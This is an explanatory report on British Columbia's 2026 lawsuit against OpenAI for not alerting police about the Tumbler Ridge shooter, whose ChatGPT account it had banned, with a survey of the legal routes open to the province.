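# British Columbia's legal action against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting

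## What happened at Tumbler Ridge, and what did OpenAI do before and after?

The government of British Columbia, Canada, is suing OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, over a mass shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge on 10 February 2026. In June 2025, OpenAI closed the shooter's ChatGPT account for breaking its rules on violence, but it did not tell the police. On 7 July 2026, the province announced that it had hired lawyers in Vancouver and California to explore how to hold OpenAI accountable for not doing so. On 21 September, it filed a lawsuit in the federal court in San Francisco, where survivors and victims' families were already suing. The allegations in all these cases remain unproven.

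OpenAI has acknowledged many of the basic facts. The dispute is over their legal significance and over other facts that only OpenAI's internal records or the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT can show.

### The attack

Tumbler Ridge is a mining town in the Canadian Rockies. It has about 2,700 people and lies near the Alberta border, more than 1,000 kilometres from Vancouver (Associated Press, *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*, 2026). The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, also serves as the town's local police.

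At about 1:20 p.m. Pacific time on 10 February, the RCMP received a report of a shooter at the secondary school. Local officers arrived within two minutes and came under fire as they approached, according to B.C. RCMP's *Tumbler Ridge fatal shootings* (2026), a news release from the next day. Inside they found the shooter, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, dead from what appeared to be a self-inflicted injury. Six other people were dead in the school: a 39-year-old educator, three girls aged 12, and two boys aged 12 and 13. Police found the bodies of the shooter's mother, 39, and half-brother, 11, in a house in the town. The RCMP said the shooter had killed them before going to the school.

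Reports of the death toll differ, mostly because the police corrected an early figure and some counts include the shooter. Fraser Valley Today's *10 people deceased, 25 injured after shootings at school and home* (2026) gives the police figure from the first evening, when they believed that one badly wounded victim had died on the way to hospital. She was alive, and the next day the RCMP corrected the figure to nine, which includes the shooter and the eight people the shooter killed. Two of the eight died at home, but the B.C. government attributed all eight deaths to the attack at the school when it announced in July that it had retained lawyers.

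The province's count of 27 wounded is even less precise. It probably adds the two victims whom air ambulances took to hospital, a 12-year-old girl and a 19-year-old woman, to the roughly 25 people whom police sent to the local clinic with "possible injuries". According to the RCMP, the clinic found no discernible physical injuries in the people it examined. The figure therefore makes most sense as a count of people who needed medical attention, rather than of gunshot victims. The girl, whom the shooter had shot three times, was still in hospital in late April, when CP24's *OpenAI CEO deeply sorry for not warning police* (2026) appeared. Her mother has sued OpenAI.

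In February the RCMP said it believed the shooter had acted alone. But in October a grand jury in Washington state charged James Bryant, 30, with conspiring to commit murder abroad, as Owen (2026) reported in *Alleged Tumbler Ridge mass shooting conspirator set to enter plea in U.S. court*. US authorities allege that Bryant colluded with the shooter online, advised on where to carry out the attack, helped set up an attempted livestream and sent money for a lighter to set off an explosive device. These allegations are also unproven.

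### What OpenAI has acknowledged

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's version in a letter of 26 February to Evan Solomon, the federal minister of artificial intelligence. In June 2025 an automated system detected the shooter's account. Human reviewers then assessed whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether the account warranted a referral, meaning a report to the police. OpenAI decided that the user had broken the policies and shut the account down, but it decided against a referral because, O'Leary wrote, it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

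OpenAI had already told the Associated Press that it had identified the account through its efforts to detect abuse, under the heading "furtherance of violent activities", and had considered referring it to the RCMP. It judged that the account did not meet its threshold for referral at the time, which was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

OpenAI has acknowledged little about its internal discussion beyond having considered a referral. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, published a more damaging account from unnamed sources in *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). They said that about a dozen employees debated the matter and that leaders decided against those who wanted to alert the police.

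Closing the shooter's first account was the only protective step OpenAI took in June 2025, and the shooter got around it with a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return under new accounts, but it missed the shooter. The company discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and then passed it to the police. O'Leary did not write when the shooter had opened it or what the shooter had used it for.

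### Flag, review, ban, referral

Flagging a user does not mean a company has concluded that the user is dangerous, though news coverage of the case often runs these steps together. OpenAI explained how they fit together in a post of 28 April 2026, *Our commitment to community safety*. The post describes OpenAI's general process at that date, ten months after the ban, and does not record what reviewers did with this account.

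OpenAI uses several kinds of software to scan what users write and how they behave, and to flag possible problems. Some are classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text into categories. Others check against blocklists or compare a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden material. A flag means that something matched a pattern, and the match may be innocent. People ask ChatGPT about massacres because they are writing a thriller, studying history, or frightened by news they have just seen.

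Human review is meant to separate those people from the rest. Trained staff look at the flagged passage, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, escalate it for closer review, or conclude that the user has broken the rules.

OpenAI bans users who break its rules badly enough. It disables the account, and may also close the person's other accounts and try to block new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI normally tells only the user about the ban, even when the reason is violence, so a ban on its own doesn't alert anyone else, such as police, parents or a school.

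OpenAI reserves police referrals for a small subset of cases, which it investigates in more depth against structured criteria, with mental health and behavioural experts helping on the difficult ones. It notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. OpenAI can therefore ban someone just for breaking a rule, but it has to predict what they will do before referring them. The company told The Wall Street Journal that it also weighs users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family.

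O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible since June 2025, to allow for a user who never spells out the target, means and timing of an attack. She added that under the new protocol the company "would refer the account banned in June 2025" if it came across that account today. She did not say that anyone had misapplied the old criteria.

The date of the change is unclear. CP24 presented the stronger policy as a response to the shooting. In a letter written sixteen days after the attack, O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago", which would mean that it began before the shooting. Even if a looser test was in place by February, it would not have affected an account closed the previous June unless someone reviewed old cases. Solomon asked for such a review when he met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 4 March. Altman confirmed that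 the company was reviewing previously flagged cases under the new standard, according to Solomon's statement in Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*.

### How the police, the governments and the public found out

OpenAI happened to meet with the province on the day of the shooting and the day after, to discuss regulation and a possible office in B.C. David Eby, B.C.'s premier, later gave reporters the timeline, according to CFJC Today's *Eby says it looks like OpenAI could have prevented 'horrific' Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026). Rick Glumac, B.C.'s minister of state for artificial intelligence, met the company at around 1:30 p.m. on 10 February, minutes after the first call to the police and before the police had alerted the press. On 11 February, Eby's principal secretary, Meghan Sali, met OpenAI's representatives a couple of hours after the police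 had named the shooter. On 12 February, OpenAI asked Sali how to contact the RCMP.

The province passed that request to its director of policing, who put the company and the police in contact. The province said in a statement quoted in Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026) that OpenAI had not told any member of the government that it might hold evidence about the shootings. An OpenAI spokesperson said of the same contact that the company had "proactively reached out" to the RCMP, which can also be true. Eby said the time frame made him angry. About a day passed between the naming of the shooter and the request for a contact. It is unclear from his timeline whether the people who met Sali on 11 February knew about the account.

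The public did not learn of this until Friday 20 February, when The Wall Street Journal published its report and OpenAI confirmed the ban. In a statement that the B.C. government (2026) released the next day, Eby called the reports "profoundly disturbing" and said that police were seeking orders to preserve any evidence held by social media and AI companies. By Monday, thirteen days after the attack, his initial view was that, from the outside, OpenAI appeared to have had a chance to prevent the killings. But the police had dealt with the shooter before, and whether a call from OpenAI would have changed anything is one of the hardest questions in the case.

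The federal government summoned OpenAI to Ottawa for Tuesday 24 February. Solomon and three cabinet colleagues met the company's representatives and were disappointed that they had brought no substantial new safety measures, as Bloomberg reported in *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). O'Leary's letter two days later was in effect the company's second attempt to offer some. In it she promised further work on the referral criteria, direct points of contact with Canadian police, better routing of distressed users to local help, and stronger detection of banned users who come back.

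Eby criticized OpenAI in these weeks but also gave it some credit. He said the company had come forward after the attack and had not tried to cover anything up, but he called its earlier decision a "colossal, horrific mistake", according to CJDC-TV's *Eby credits OpenAI for coming clean after mass killings in Tumbler Ridge*. On 5 March, he and the town's mayor, Darryl Krakowka, held a conference call with Altman and O'Leary. Altman agreed to apologize to the town and to help draw up recommendations for mandatory reporting, according to CJDC-TV's *OpenAI CEO agreed to apologize to Tumbler Ridge community, says B.C. premier*. Citing a review by his staff, Eby said OpenAI seemed to have better reporting standards than similar companies operating in Canada. He still thought those standards were not good enough, because companies could choose not to report.

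### The apology

Altman's letter is dated 23 April, seven weeks after the call. The local news site Tumbler RidgeLines printed it in full the next day in *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge* (2026). Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not told the police about the shooter's account when it banned it the previous June. He said he had waited because he, Eby and Krakowka had agreed the community needed time to grieve, and he repeated his commitment to work with governments to prevent another such attack.

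In the short letter, Altman apologized specifically for OpenAI not calling the police. He did not write that the company was legally obliged to call them or that a call would have saved anyone, and the lawsuits depend on both points. A spokesperson confirmed that the letter was genuine and declined to comment further, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026).

Eby shared the letter online and called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" for the devastation done to the families. In a September statement from the B.C. government (2026), Attorney General Niki Sharma said that Altman's and O'Leary's commitments "have yet to be matched by meaningful action" for the people most affected.

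### What a province can do, and what a lawsuit can decide

Canada's constitution divides lawmaking power between the federal Parliament and the provincial legislatures. The provinces are responsible for schools, hospitals and most of the law that governs private disputes, and they run the courts that hear most of those disputes. Only Parliament can make criminal law, though provincial prosecutors handle most criminal cases.

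The province therefore cannot create a new crime of failing to report a dangerous user. Eby has instead pressed the federal government for a national threshold for reporting, and the B.C. government has asked it for "consistent, Canada-wide standards for all AI companies". The province bears much of the cost of an event like this one because it pays for hospital care and schools. It also wants support for rebuilding in Tumbler Ridge, including a new school. A government can sue over its losses, as a person or a company can.

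In a civil lawsuit, the plaintiff asks a court to find that the defendant broke a legal obligation and caused a loss, and to order a remedy, usually money. The plaintiff must usually show that the claim is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction. The court can make witnesses testify under oath and order each side to hand over documents. It cannot convict OpenAI or its executives of a crime, send anyone to prison, or write reporting rules for the whole AI industry. But a judgment against OpenAI would give other AI companies a strong reason to change their own reporting rules.

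The case may also end without establishing what happened. The parties could settle, or a judge could dismiss the case early, either because it belongs in a different court or because the alleged conduct, even if proven, would not break the law. To decide the second question, the judge assumes the factual allegations are true without testing them, so an early win for either side would reveal very little about what OpenAI's staff knew. The people of Tumbler Ridge may learn more from a coroner's inquest, a public hearing into the deaths that can lead to recommendations but does not assign legal blame. CP24 reported in April that the inquest was expected to examine the role of AI, but no date had been set.

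## What did British Columbia announce in July 2026, and how did it become a lawsuit?

For nearly five months after the shooting, the province did not commit to suing OpenAI. In March, when a lawsuit against the company was already under way, Sharma said it was too early to tell whether the government would join that suit or start its own, as Depner (2026) reported for the Canadian Press. On 7 July she told a news conference in Vancouver that the province had hired lawyers, and the province sued on 21 September.

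Later coverage tends to merge the last two steps. In a CTV News report on the filing, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, Weichel (2026) described the lawsuit as "first announced back in July". That is a fair summary of what Sharma wanted, but the province's own documents were more cautiously worded until September.

### The announcement of 7 July

In its news release, the province named two law firms, CFM Lawyers in Vancouver and Stranch, Jennings & Garvey for California. The B.C. government had asked them to look for ways to hold "OpenAI and its decision-makers" accountable for not telling the police about the shooter's activity on ChatGPT. It also wanted support for rebuilding in Tumbler Ridge, including building a new school. The province did not complain in the release about how the chatbot answered the shooter or about the second account, but its lawsuit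 would go further.

The province described the shooter's activity in stronger terms than OpenAI has used. It wrote of "explicit, flagged threats" and cited "internal reports from OpenAI", which it did not identify. OpenAI has not acknowledged that the shooter made explicit threats, and said it did not call the police because it had seen no credible and imminent planning. The province had probably not read the conversations, because Sharma said in September that it had asked OpenAI for them and OpenAI had refused. The province's description most likely came from press reports and the families' lawsuits.

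The province also did not explain whom it meant by "decision-makers". Seven families had sued both OpenAI and Altman personally in April (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*), and the term left room for the province to do the same. Sharma said that executives, like their companies, should have to answer for their conduct when the public is in danger. She compared the move with B.C.'s earlier lawsuits against tobacco and opioid manufacturers.

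The province said it hired a firm in California to assess directly what remedies were available in the state where OpenAI has its headquarters. Its lawyer there is Lesley Weaver, a member of Stranch, Jennings & Garvey, whose work includes privacy cases, class actions and mass torts (claims by many people over the same harmful conduct). Her firm's task included advising on "jurisdictional strategies", meaning where to sue. Hiring Weaver did not commit the province to an American court, though it would have had less need of her if it only wanted to sue at home.

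Weaver was much less restrained than her client. In a press release that day, Stranch, Jennings & Garvey (2026) quoted her as saying that an organization that knows of a coming mass-casualty attack and stays silent to protect its valuation "becomes complicit in criminal activities". She also told institutional investors to consider the human harm before investing in OpenAI's stock-market listing, rumoured to be worth $1 trillion.

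Weaver's statement was advocacy, and she offered no evidence in the release that OpenAI's valuation had influenced the decision about the shooter's account. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later rejected a similar accusation from the families' side, telling NPR it was "completely untrue" that political or public relations factors were at play. Weaver's appeal to investors suggests she also hoped to put pressure on OpenAI outside court, when the company had reason to worry about its reputation.

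### "Explore" or "pursue"?

The province's release was unclear about whether the province had decided to sue or was still considering it. In the summary at the top, the province said it had retained counsel "to explore legal options", but in the first sentence of the main text it said it had retained them "to pursue legal action". A few paragraphs later, it said the lawyers were exploring "all legal avenues" and that any legal action by the province "would be" separate from the families' cases.

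Reporters described the announcement differently. Burns (2026), in *B.C. eyes lawsuit over Tumbler Ridge shooting* for the legal news service Law360, and Owen (2026), in *B.C. may 'use the courts' to sue OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge shooting* for the Canadian Press, chose cautious headlines. But both wrote in their opening sentences that the province had hired lawyers "to pursue legal action", which kept the ambiguity of the release. The local news site Energeticcity.ca combined the two phrases in its headline, *Government to pursue legal options against OpenAI, retains counsel*. The Vancouver outlet Daily Hive wrote about what the province wanted, in *B.C. wants to sue OpenAI in aftermath of Tumbler Ridge*.

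CTV News ran a stronger headline, *B.C. prepping lawsuit against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge tragedy, attorney general says* (Weichel, 2026). Sharma's tone at the news conference supports the view that the province was already working on a case. "We are prepared to take this fight to them," she said, according to a version of the same story on CJDC-TV.

By the end of the day, the province had hired two firms and decided to keep any case of its own separate from the families'. It had not announced a definite decision to sue, which court it would use, which people it would name, what law it would rely on or how much money it would claim. It gave no estimate of legal costs in the release and set no date for a decision.

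The province most likely wanted to sue and was waiting for its lawyers to work out whether it could, and how. This fits the subheading of the California firm's press release, which described the province as "considering" legal action, and Sharma's statement eight weeks later that she was still exploring the options. The best verb journalists have used for the July announcement may be "planned," which appears in *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (2026), a September Agence France-Presse report published by the Jamaica Observer.

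The announcement also drew some early scepticism. In *British Columbia is suing OpenAI*, a lawyer writing on Substack as kylaleelawyer took the bold reading for granted but called the legal theory new and the obstacles real. She also criticized the government for leaving a faster tool "sitting in a drawer". She questioned the province's choice of method but did not dispute that OpenAI had questions to answer.

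Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, becoming the first US state to do so, according to Bond. Its complaint accuses the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for children, and failing to warn users of its dangers. B.C.'s July announcement focused on OpenAI's decision not to contact police, a narrower complaint that is harder to fit into existing law.

### The statement of 2 September

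The province said little more until the number of lawsuits rose sharply. On 2 September, thirty people who had been at the school during the attack, including students, teachers and a principal, sued OpenAI and Altman in the federal court in San Francisco, where seven cases from April were already pending.

Sharma backed the new plaintiffs the same day. In a provincial government statement, she said that OpenAI had made "no meaningful efforts to address the harm" to the people affected, and that action had not matched the commitments Altman and O'Leary had made. She announced nothing new about the province's own plans. She said it was continuing to "explore all available legal options" and that any case it brought would be separate, though it would work closely with the families.

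She did not say which commitments she meant, and the ones on record make her criticism harder to judge than it sounds. Altman's promises on the March call were to apologize and to help with reporting rules. CJDC-TV reported that OpenAI confirmed these promises to CTV News that evening. O'Leary's letter dealt with OpenAI's own procedures. None of these commitments included compensation.

Sharma, however, complained that OpenAI had not done enough "for the people most affected", which suggests she meant help for survivors and bereaved families. The March call may provide a basis for that complaint. According to RED FM's *OpenAI CEO to apologize to Tumbler Ridge community* (2026), the participants agreed that an apology alone would not be enough. Neither Eby's account of the call nor OpenAI's confirmation makes clear whether they also agreed on what else OpenAI should do for the town. Sharma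 may have been holding OpenAI to an understanding that the two sides never spelled out in public, or she may have thought that the apology created an obligation to do more.

Kwon answered the new lawsuits that day in a social media post and an email to NPR. He said OpenAI was approaching the litigation with respect for the families and the legal process, and would "continue to engage in good faith". He defended the staff who decide whether to refer users to the police. He said their judgment "is not infallible", but he was speaking about difficult decisions in general and did not say they had got this one wrong.

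News outlets quoted one of Kwon's phrases in two ways, with nearly opposite meanings. In Bond's NPR report, OpenAI's teams "work hard to define standards" for contacting the police. In the Canadian Press story that CFJC Today ran as *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026), they employ "hard-to-define standards". The NPR version sounds more like what a company would say while defending a lawsuit, and the other may be a transcription error, so quoting Kwon as admitting that the standards were vague could be inaccurate.

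### The mediation

The next day, at an unrelated event in Prince George, Eby gave a new explanation for the thirty lawsuits. He said they resulted from OpenAI walking away from a mediation process, and he called its conduct inexcusable and disgraceful, according to CP24's *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

In mediation, a neutral person helps the two sides of a dispute look for a settlement. The mediator cannot impose one, and either side can usually leave. The talks are normally confidential, so people can make offers without having those offers used against them later.

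In his reported remarks, Eby did not name the mediator or the participants, or give the dates of the talks or the sum at stake, if money was discussed. Because he blamed the breakdown for the new lawsuits, the plaintiffs in those cases or their lawyers were probably involved. It is unclear whether the province was a party to the talks, observed them or only heard about them from others. Sharma had not mentioned mediation in her statement the day before, although a collapse of talks would have been an obvious example of the failure she was describing.

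The reason the mediation ended is also unclear. "Walked away" could mean that OpenAI refused to negotiate at all, or equally that it made an offer, the other side rejected it and OpenAI declined to raise it. The first would reflect much worse on OpenAI, and Eby had an interest in that version because he was announcing his support for the people suing the company.

OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Canadian Press. The agency's story included Kwon's line about engaging in good faith, but Kwon had written it in response to the lawsuits, before Eby spoke, so it should not count as a denial that OpenAI had left the talks. Eby is the only source for that claim, and OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied it in any known public statement.

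Eby called on Altman "to be good to his word" and put the situation right, so that the plaintiffs would not have to relive the attack in court. He took the breakdown as proof that AI companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves, and said governments had to protect children through lawsuits or regulation. He also described OpenAI's failure to report the shooter as "negligence". A legal finding of negligence would depend on whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty to act, which no judge had decided.

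Eby also said that the province intended to join the litigation, provided that this did not interfere with the families' access to justice. This was firmer than anything Sharma had said the day before, and it seemed to differ from the separate case she had been promising. The two positions proved compatible, because the province would file its own lawsuit in the same court as the families.

### The lawsuit of 21 September

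The province filed its lawsuit in San Francisco eighteen days after Eby's remarks. Sharma said at a news conference in Vancouver that the case would focus on OpenAI's "failure to notify law enforcement". When reporters asked why she had gone to an American court, she answered that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report the shooter. Weichel also reported that Sharma described the case as "running parallel" to the families' lawsuits, with the province's lawyers in close contact with theirs.

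The timing was awkward for OpenAI, which had asked the court the week before to dismiss dozens of the existing claims, partly on the ground that a dispute about a B.C. town, its police and its schools belonged in B.C. The B.C. government's decision to sue in California does not settle where the cases should be heard, but it made OpenAI's argument look less like deference to the province.

Sharma's written statement, which appeared as Rossland Telegraph's *Attorney General's statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI* (2026), differs from the July release in a few ways. She said without the earlier uncertainty that B.C. "is filing a lawsuit". She referred only to a lawsuit against OpenAI, dropping the phrase "decision-makers", which had appeared in July and again on 2 September. She also mentioned "threats made on its platform" without calling them explicit. She added that the province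 was working closely on the case with the board of education for School District 59, Peace River South, which runs the public schools in Tumbler Ridge.

Sharma also announced that she had written to three federal ministers, including Solomon, proposing Criminal Code amendments to create "a pathway to human accountability for AI's actions". By announcing the letter with the lawsuit, she presented the case as part of a campaign for new national rules as well as a claim for the province's losses. The two efforts do not conflict, and she was open about pursuing both, though critics could call the combination political.

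Officials said that if the province wins, the proceeds will go towards supporting Tumbler Ridge, including its new school. Workers had begun tearing down the old one over the summer. The new school does not appear to depend on a court victory. In June, the federal and provincial governments announced $200 million for the school and a health centre, according to a headline that accompanied Weichel's July report. If that funding holds, money from OpenAI might mostly offset public spending already promised, or pay for things the $200 million does not cover.

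Rice Parsons Leoni & Elliott, the Vancouver firm that represents victims and their families, welcomed the government's involvement. A provincial lawsuit could help the families because a government can afford a long case and has its own reasons to demand OpenAI's records. But the province's losses and political aims differ from the families', which is presumably why Eby had promised not to get in their way.

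OpenAI declined CTV's request for an interview. In an emailed statement, a spokesperson called the shooting "an unspeakable tragedy" and said the company remained committed to working with governments and law enforcement, but did not respond to the allegations in the lawsuit. Sharma said OpenAI "still has an opportunity to demonstrate accountability" by strengthening its safeguards, being more transparent and taking concrete steps to prevent another attack.

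## Which legal routes does a province have, and what losses can it recover?

British Columbia paid many of the costs that followed the shooting, but that alone does not entitle it to repayment. Courts generally expect governments to pay for emergencies out of taxes. To recover its costs, a government usually needs a statute that allows it to do so, or a loss that a private person could also sue over.

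The province had four options. It could bring an ordinary negligence claim in its own courts, claim treatment costs under an existing B.C. statute, pass a new statute, or sue in the United States. Suing in California did not automatically rule out the other three, though the province cannot collect twice for the same loss.

### An ordinary negligence claim at home

The province could sue for negligence in the Supreme Court of British Columbia, the province's main trial court. It would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty to take reasonable care, breached that duty, and caused a loss of a kind the law compensates.

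The defendant must have owed the duty to the plaintiff. The people in the school were in physical danger, while the province lost money, so even if OpenAI owed the students a duty, it did not necessarily owe one to the province.

"Pure economic loss" is financial loss that does not result from injury to the plaintiff's own body or property. Courts are wary of claims for it because one careless act can cost many people money. In *1688782 Ontario Inc. v. Maple Leaf Foods* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a claim by sandwich-shop franchisees against a meat company for business they lost after the company recalled contaminated meat.

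Governments have more success recovering losses when someone damages public property. In *British Columbia v. Canadian Forest Products* (2004), a logging company had to pay the province's costs of fighting a forest fire on public land and restoring the burned area, but the province failed to get compensation for the environmental value of the trees. The province may not be able to claim for the Tumbler Ridge school in the same way, because in B.C. the local board of education normally holds title to a school building. This may help explain why the province is working on its case with the board of School District 59.

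No Canadian court has decided whether a technology company owes a duty to warn in circumstances like these, or whether someone can sue a California company in Canada over a decision it made in California. Lee, a lawyer who writes on Substack as kylaleelawyer, raised both points in July in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*. She also suggested that the province was claiming its own costs partly because B.C.'s Family Compensation Act sharply limits what anyone can recover for the death of a child. The Act mattered to the families, whose Canadian lawyers told CFJC Today that murdered children's estates cannot claim damages from OpenAI in B.C., and that Canada's largest punitive award is only $1.5 million. But the Act seems a weaker explanation for the province's choice, because a government generally could not sue for a family's grief.

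### Claiming the cost of treatment

B.C. pays most hospital and doctors' bills through public insurance, so an injured person usually has no medical bills to recover from whoever caused the injury. Section 8 of the province's *Health Care Costs Recovery Act* (2008) gives the government an independent right to sue the wrongdoer, in its own name and without the patient's permission, for the cost of past treatment and expected future care.

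The province mostly uses this law for routine accidents. The health ministry's guide, *Third Party Liability*, lists slips and falls, boating, skiing, fires and explosions among the typical cases. But the act defines a wrongdoer broadly enough to include OpenAI. The definition covers anyone whose "negligent or wrongful act or omission causes or contributes to" an injury, and failing to call the police is an omission.

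The act does not create a duty to warn, so the province would still have to prove that the omission was negligent or otherwise wrongful. Once it had proved liability, proving the treatment costs would be unusually easy, because a certificate from the minister is conclusive proof of past and future costs and OpenAI could not dispute the figure.

The rule on shared fault would also help the province, even if a court found OpenAI only slightly at fault. Under section 17, wrongdoers are jointly liable for their combined share of the loss. If treatment cost $10 million and the court found the shooter 90% at fault and OpenAI 10%, their combined share would be the whole amount. The province could collect all $10 million from OpenAI, leaving the company to seek $9 million from the shooter's estate.

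Under section 13, nobody may settle an injury claim with an alleged wrongdoer unless the minister has had notice of the terms and consented in writing. A defendant who settles without giving notice owes the province the full cost of treatment as a debt. It is unclear how far these rules bind people suing in San Francisco, and some of the wording is written for a B.C. court. But OpenAI would be taking a risk if it ignored these rules when settling with injured survivors. Payments to victims rank ahead of payments to the province unless the province obtains its judgment or settlement first.

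The act does not normally cover injuries at work, including those to teachers and other school staff, if the province's workers' compensation fund pays for them. But it does apply once someone starts a lawsuit over the injury. Some of the people who sued OpenAI in September are teachers, so the province may be able to claim for their treatment.

This route remains open until at least August 2028, because the province gets at least six months beyond the injured person's own deadline, which in B.C. is normally two years. However, the act covers only health care. The province recovered about $6.6 million under it in the 2023–24 fiscal year, from all kinds of accidents combined (Government of British Columbia, 2025). That is about 3% of the $200 million rebuilding commitment for Tumbler Ridge.

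### The tobacco and opioid statutes

B.C. has written new law when ordinary law has not been enough. It had a strong financial reason to do so for tobacco, because it estimated that it was spending $500 million a year treating sick smokers, according to Lexpert's *British Columbia Renews Tobacco Industry Action*. Its first attempt failed in 2000, when a judge struck down an early version of the tobacco statute for reaching beyond the province's territory. The legislature rewrote the statute, and the province sued again in January 2001.

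A government suing tobacco companies over a million smokers would ordinarily have to prove why each one took up smoking, whether cigarettes made that person ill, and what the treatment cost. British Columbia's *Tobacco Damages and Health Care Costs Recovery Act* (2000) lets the province claim for the whole population at once, without identifying individual patients.

The government has to prove that a manufacturer broke a legal duty to people in B.C., that its type of product can cause disease, and that the product was on sale in B.C. at the time. The court must then presume that the smokers would not have been exposed to the product without the wrongdoing, and that the exposure made some of them ill or put them at risk. It works out the total cost and divides it by market share:

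*a company's bill = total cost of care × the company's share of B.C. sales*

If the care cost $1 billion and a company had 30% of the market, the company would initially be liable for $300 million. It could then try to reduce that amount by proving that its wrongdoing did not cause the exposure or the illness. Normally the plaintiff has to prove causation, so the act shifts a heavy burden onto the defendant.

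The act makes statistical studies admissible as proof of causation and cost. It also applies to wrongs committed before the legislature passed it, however old, and gave the government two years to sue even if the original deadline had expired.

The tobacco companies argued that the act violated judicial independence and their right to a fair trial. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected both arguments in *British Columbia v. Imperial Tobacco Canada Ltd* (2005) and found that B.C. had the closest connection to the claim, according to the summary in Tobacco Control Laws' *British Columbia v. Imperial Tobacco Canada*. It also held that Canada's constitution does not generally forbid retroactive laws outside criminal law. In 2011 the court rejected the companies' attempt to shift some of the liability to the federal government, which had encouraged them to make light cigarettes, as described in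 JURIST's *Canada Supreme Court rules against tobacco industry in two major cases* (2011).

British Columbia's *Opioid Damages and Health Care Costs Recovery Act* (2018) widened the tobacco act's model by letting the province sue wholesalers and the consultants who advised them on sales, as well as manufacturers. It also has a section on the joint liability of directors and officers, so it is a closer precedent than the tobacco act for Sharma's interest in "decision-makers".

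The opioid act also lets B.C. sue on behalf of other Canadian governments in one class action. The drug company Sanis argued that one province could not legislate about other governments' claims, but the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the provision on 29 November 2024. Brooke (2024) called the ruling "a significant victory for people across Canada" in *BC proceeds with cost-recovery of treating opioid-related disease*.

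These statutes have brought in substantial sums, though slowly. In March 2025 an Ontario court approved a $32.5 billion settlement with the three big Canadian tobacco companies, of which about $24 billion goes to the provinces and territories. B.C. will receive more than $3 billion over many years. The approval came 24 years after the province filed its second lawsuit, and the settlement's size owed much to the claims of other provinces and of smokers in Quebec. The opioid litigation has brought in much less. In 2022 Purdue Pharma's Canadian company agreed to pay $150 million to all the governments together, which The Link described as the first settlement of its kind in Canada.

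Sharma compared the OpenAI case to this litigation, but B.C. has no AI equivalent of the statute that made the litigation powerful. The comparison describes a political habit of suing large companies better than the province's legal position.

The province could pass such a statute, and the 2005 ruling suggests that a retroactive one could survive a constitutional challenge. Market shares and population statistics would be of little use because the case involves one company and one attack. A presumption about causation would be more useful. In an ordinary lawsuit, the province must prove that a call to the police would have made a difference, but a statute could require OpenAI to prove that it would not have. However, a law aimed at one company over one past event would look much less fair than one covering an industry that had sold harmful products for decades. To recover the cost of a school,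 the law would also have to go beyond both models, which cover only health care.

### The bill B.C. shelved in 2024

On 14 March 2024, two years before the shooting, Eby's government introduced Bill 12, the Public Health Accountability and Cost Recovery Act. The bill would have extended the approach used for tobacco and opioids to other products and services that harm people's health, and the government had social media companies particularly in mind. *BC Government Introduces Bill 12*, by the Vancouver law firm Lawson Lundell, describes a "direct and sweeping right of action" to recover health care costs.

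Business groups objected that almost any company could be a target under the bill, and a legal expert criticized its breadth in Law360 Canada's *Scope of proposed B.C. health care cost recovery legislation 'incessantly broad'*. The government put the bill on hold on 23 April 2024, less than six weeks after introducing it. By then, Meta, Snap, TikTok and X had agreed to work with the province on online safety. The bill lapsed when the legislature dissolved for that autumn's election.

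In 2024 Eby gave up a right to sue in return for talks with technology companies, but in September 2026 he said that AI companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves. It is hard to say how much the bill would have helped with Tumbler Ridge. Under a law like the earlier acts, the province would still have had to show that OpenAI broke a legal duty, and it can already claim treatment costs from someone who did. The main gain would probably have been easier rules of proof.

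### A government plaintiff in an American court

A foreign province can sue in a US federal court. By statute, those courts can hear a foreign state's claim against American citizens when more than $75,000 is at stake, and the definition of a foreign state includes its political subdivisions. Foreign governments have sued American companies many times. Mexico's claims against American gun makers reached the US Supreme Court, where they failed in 2025 because of a federal law that protects the gun industry.

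A foreign government, however, has to sue over its own losses. American states can sometimes sue to protect their residents' general welfare, under the doctrine of *parens patriae* ("parent of the country"). In *Estados Unidos Mexicanos v. DeCoster* (2000), a federal appeals court in Boston refused to let Mexico do the same for Mexican workers on egg farms in Maine. So B.C. probably could not sue for what the people of Tumbler Ridge suffered.

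The best-known Canadian defeat of this kind is *Attorney General of Canada v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Holdings* (2001). Canada accused the company of helping smugglers bring cigarettes back into Canada to avoid Canadian tobacco taxes. It sued under the US racketeering statute for the lost taxes and the extra cost of policing. The federal appeals court in New York dismissed the case because of the revenue rule, an old principle that one country's courts do not collect another country's taxes. The court also rejected the claim for policing costs because it saw them as part of the same effort to enforce Canadian tax law.

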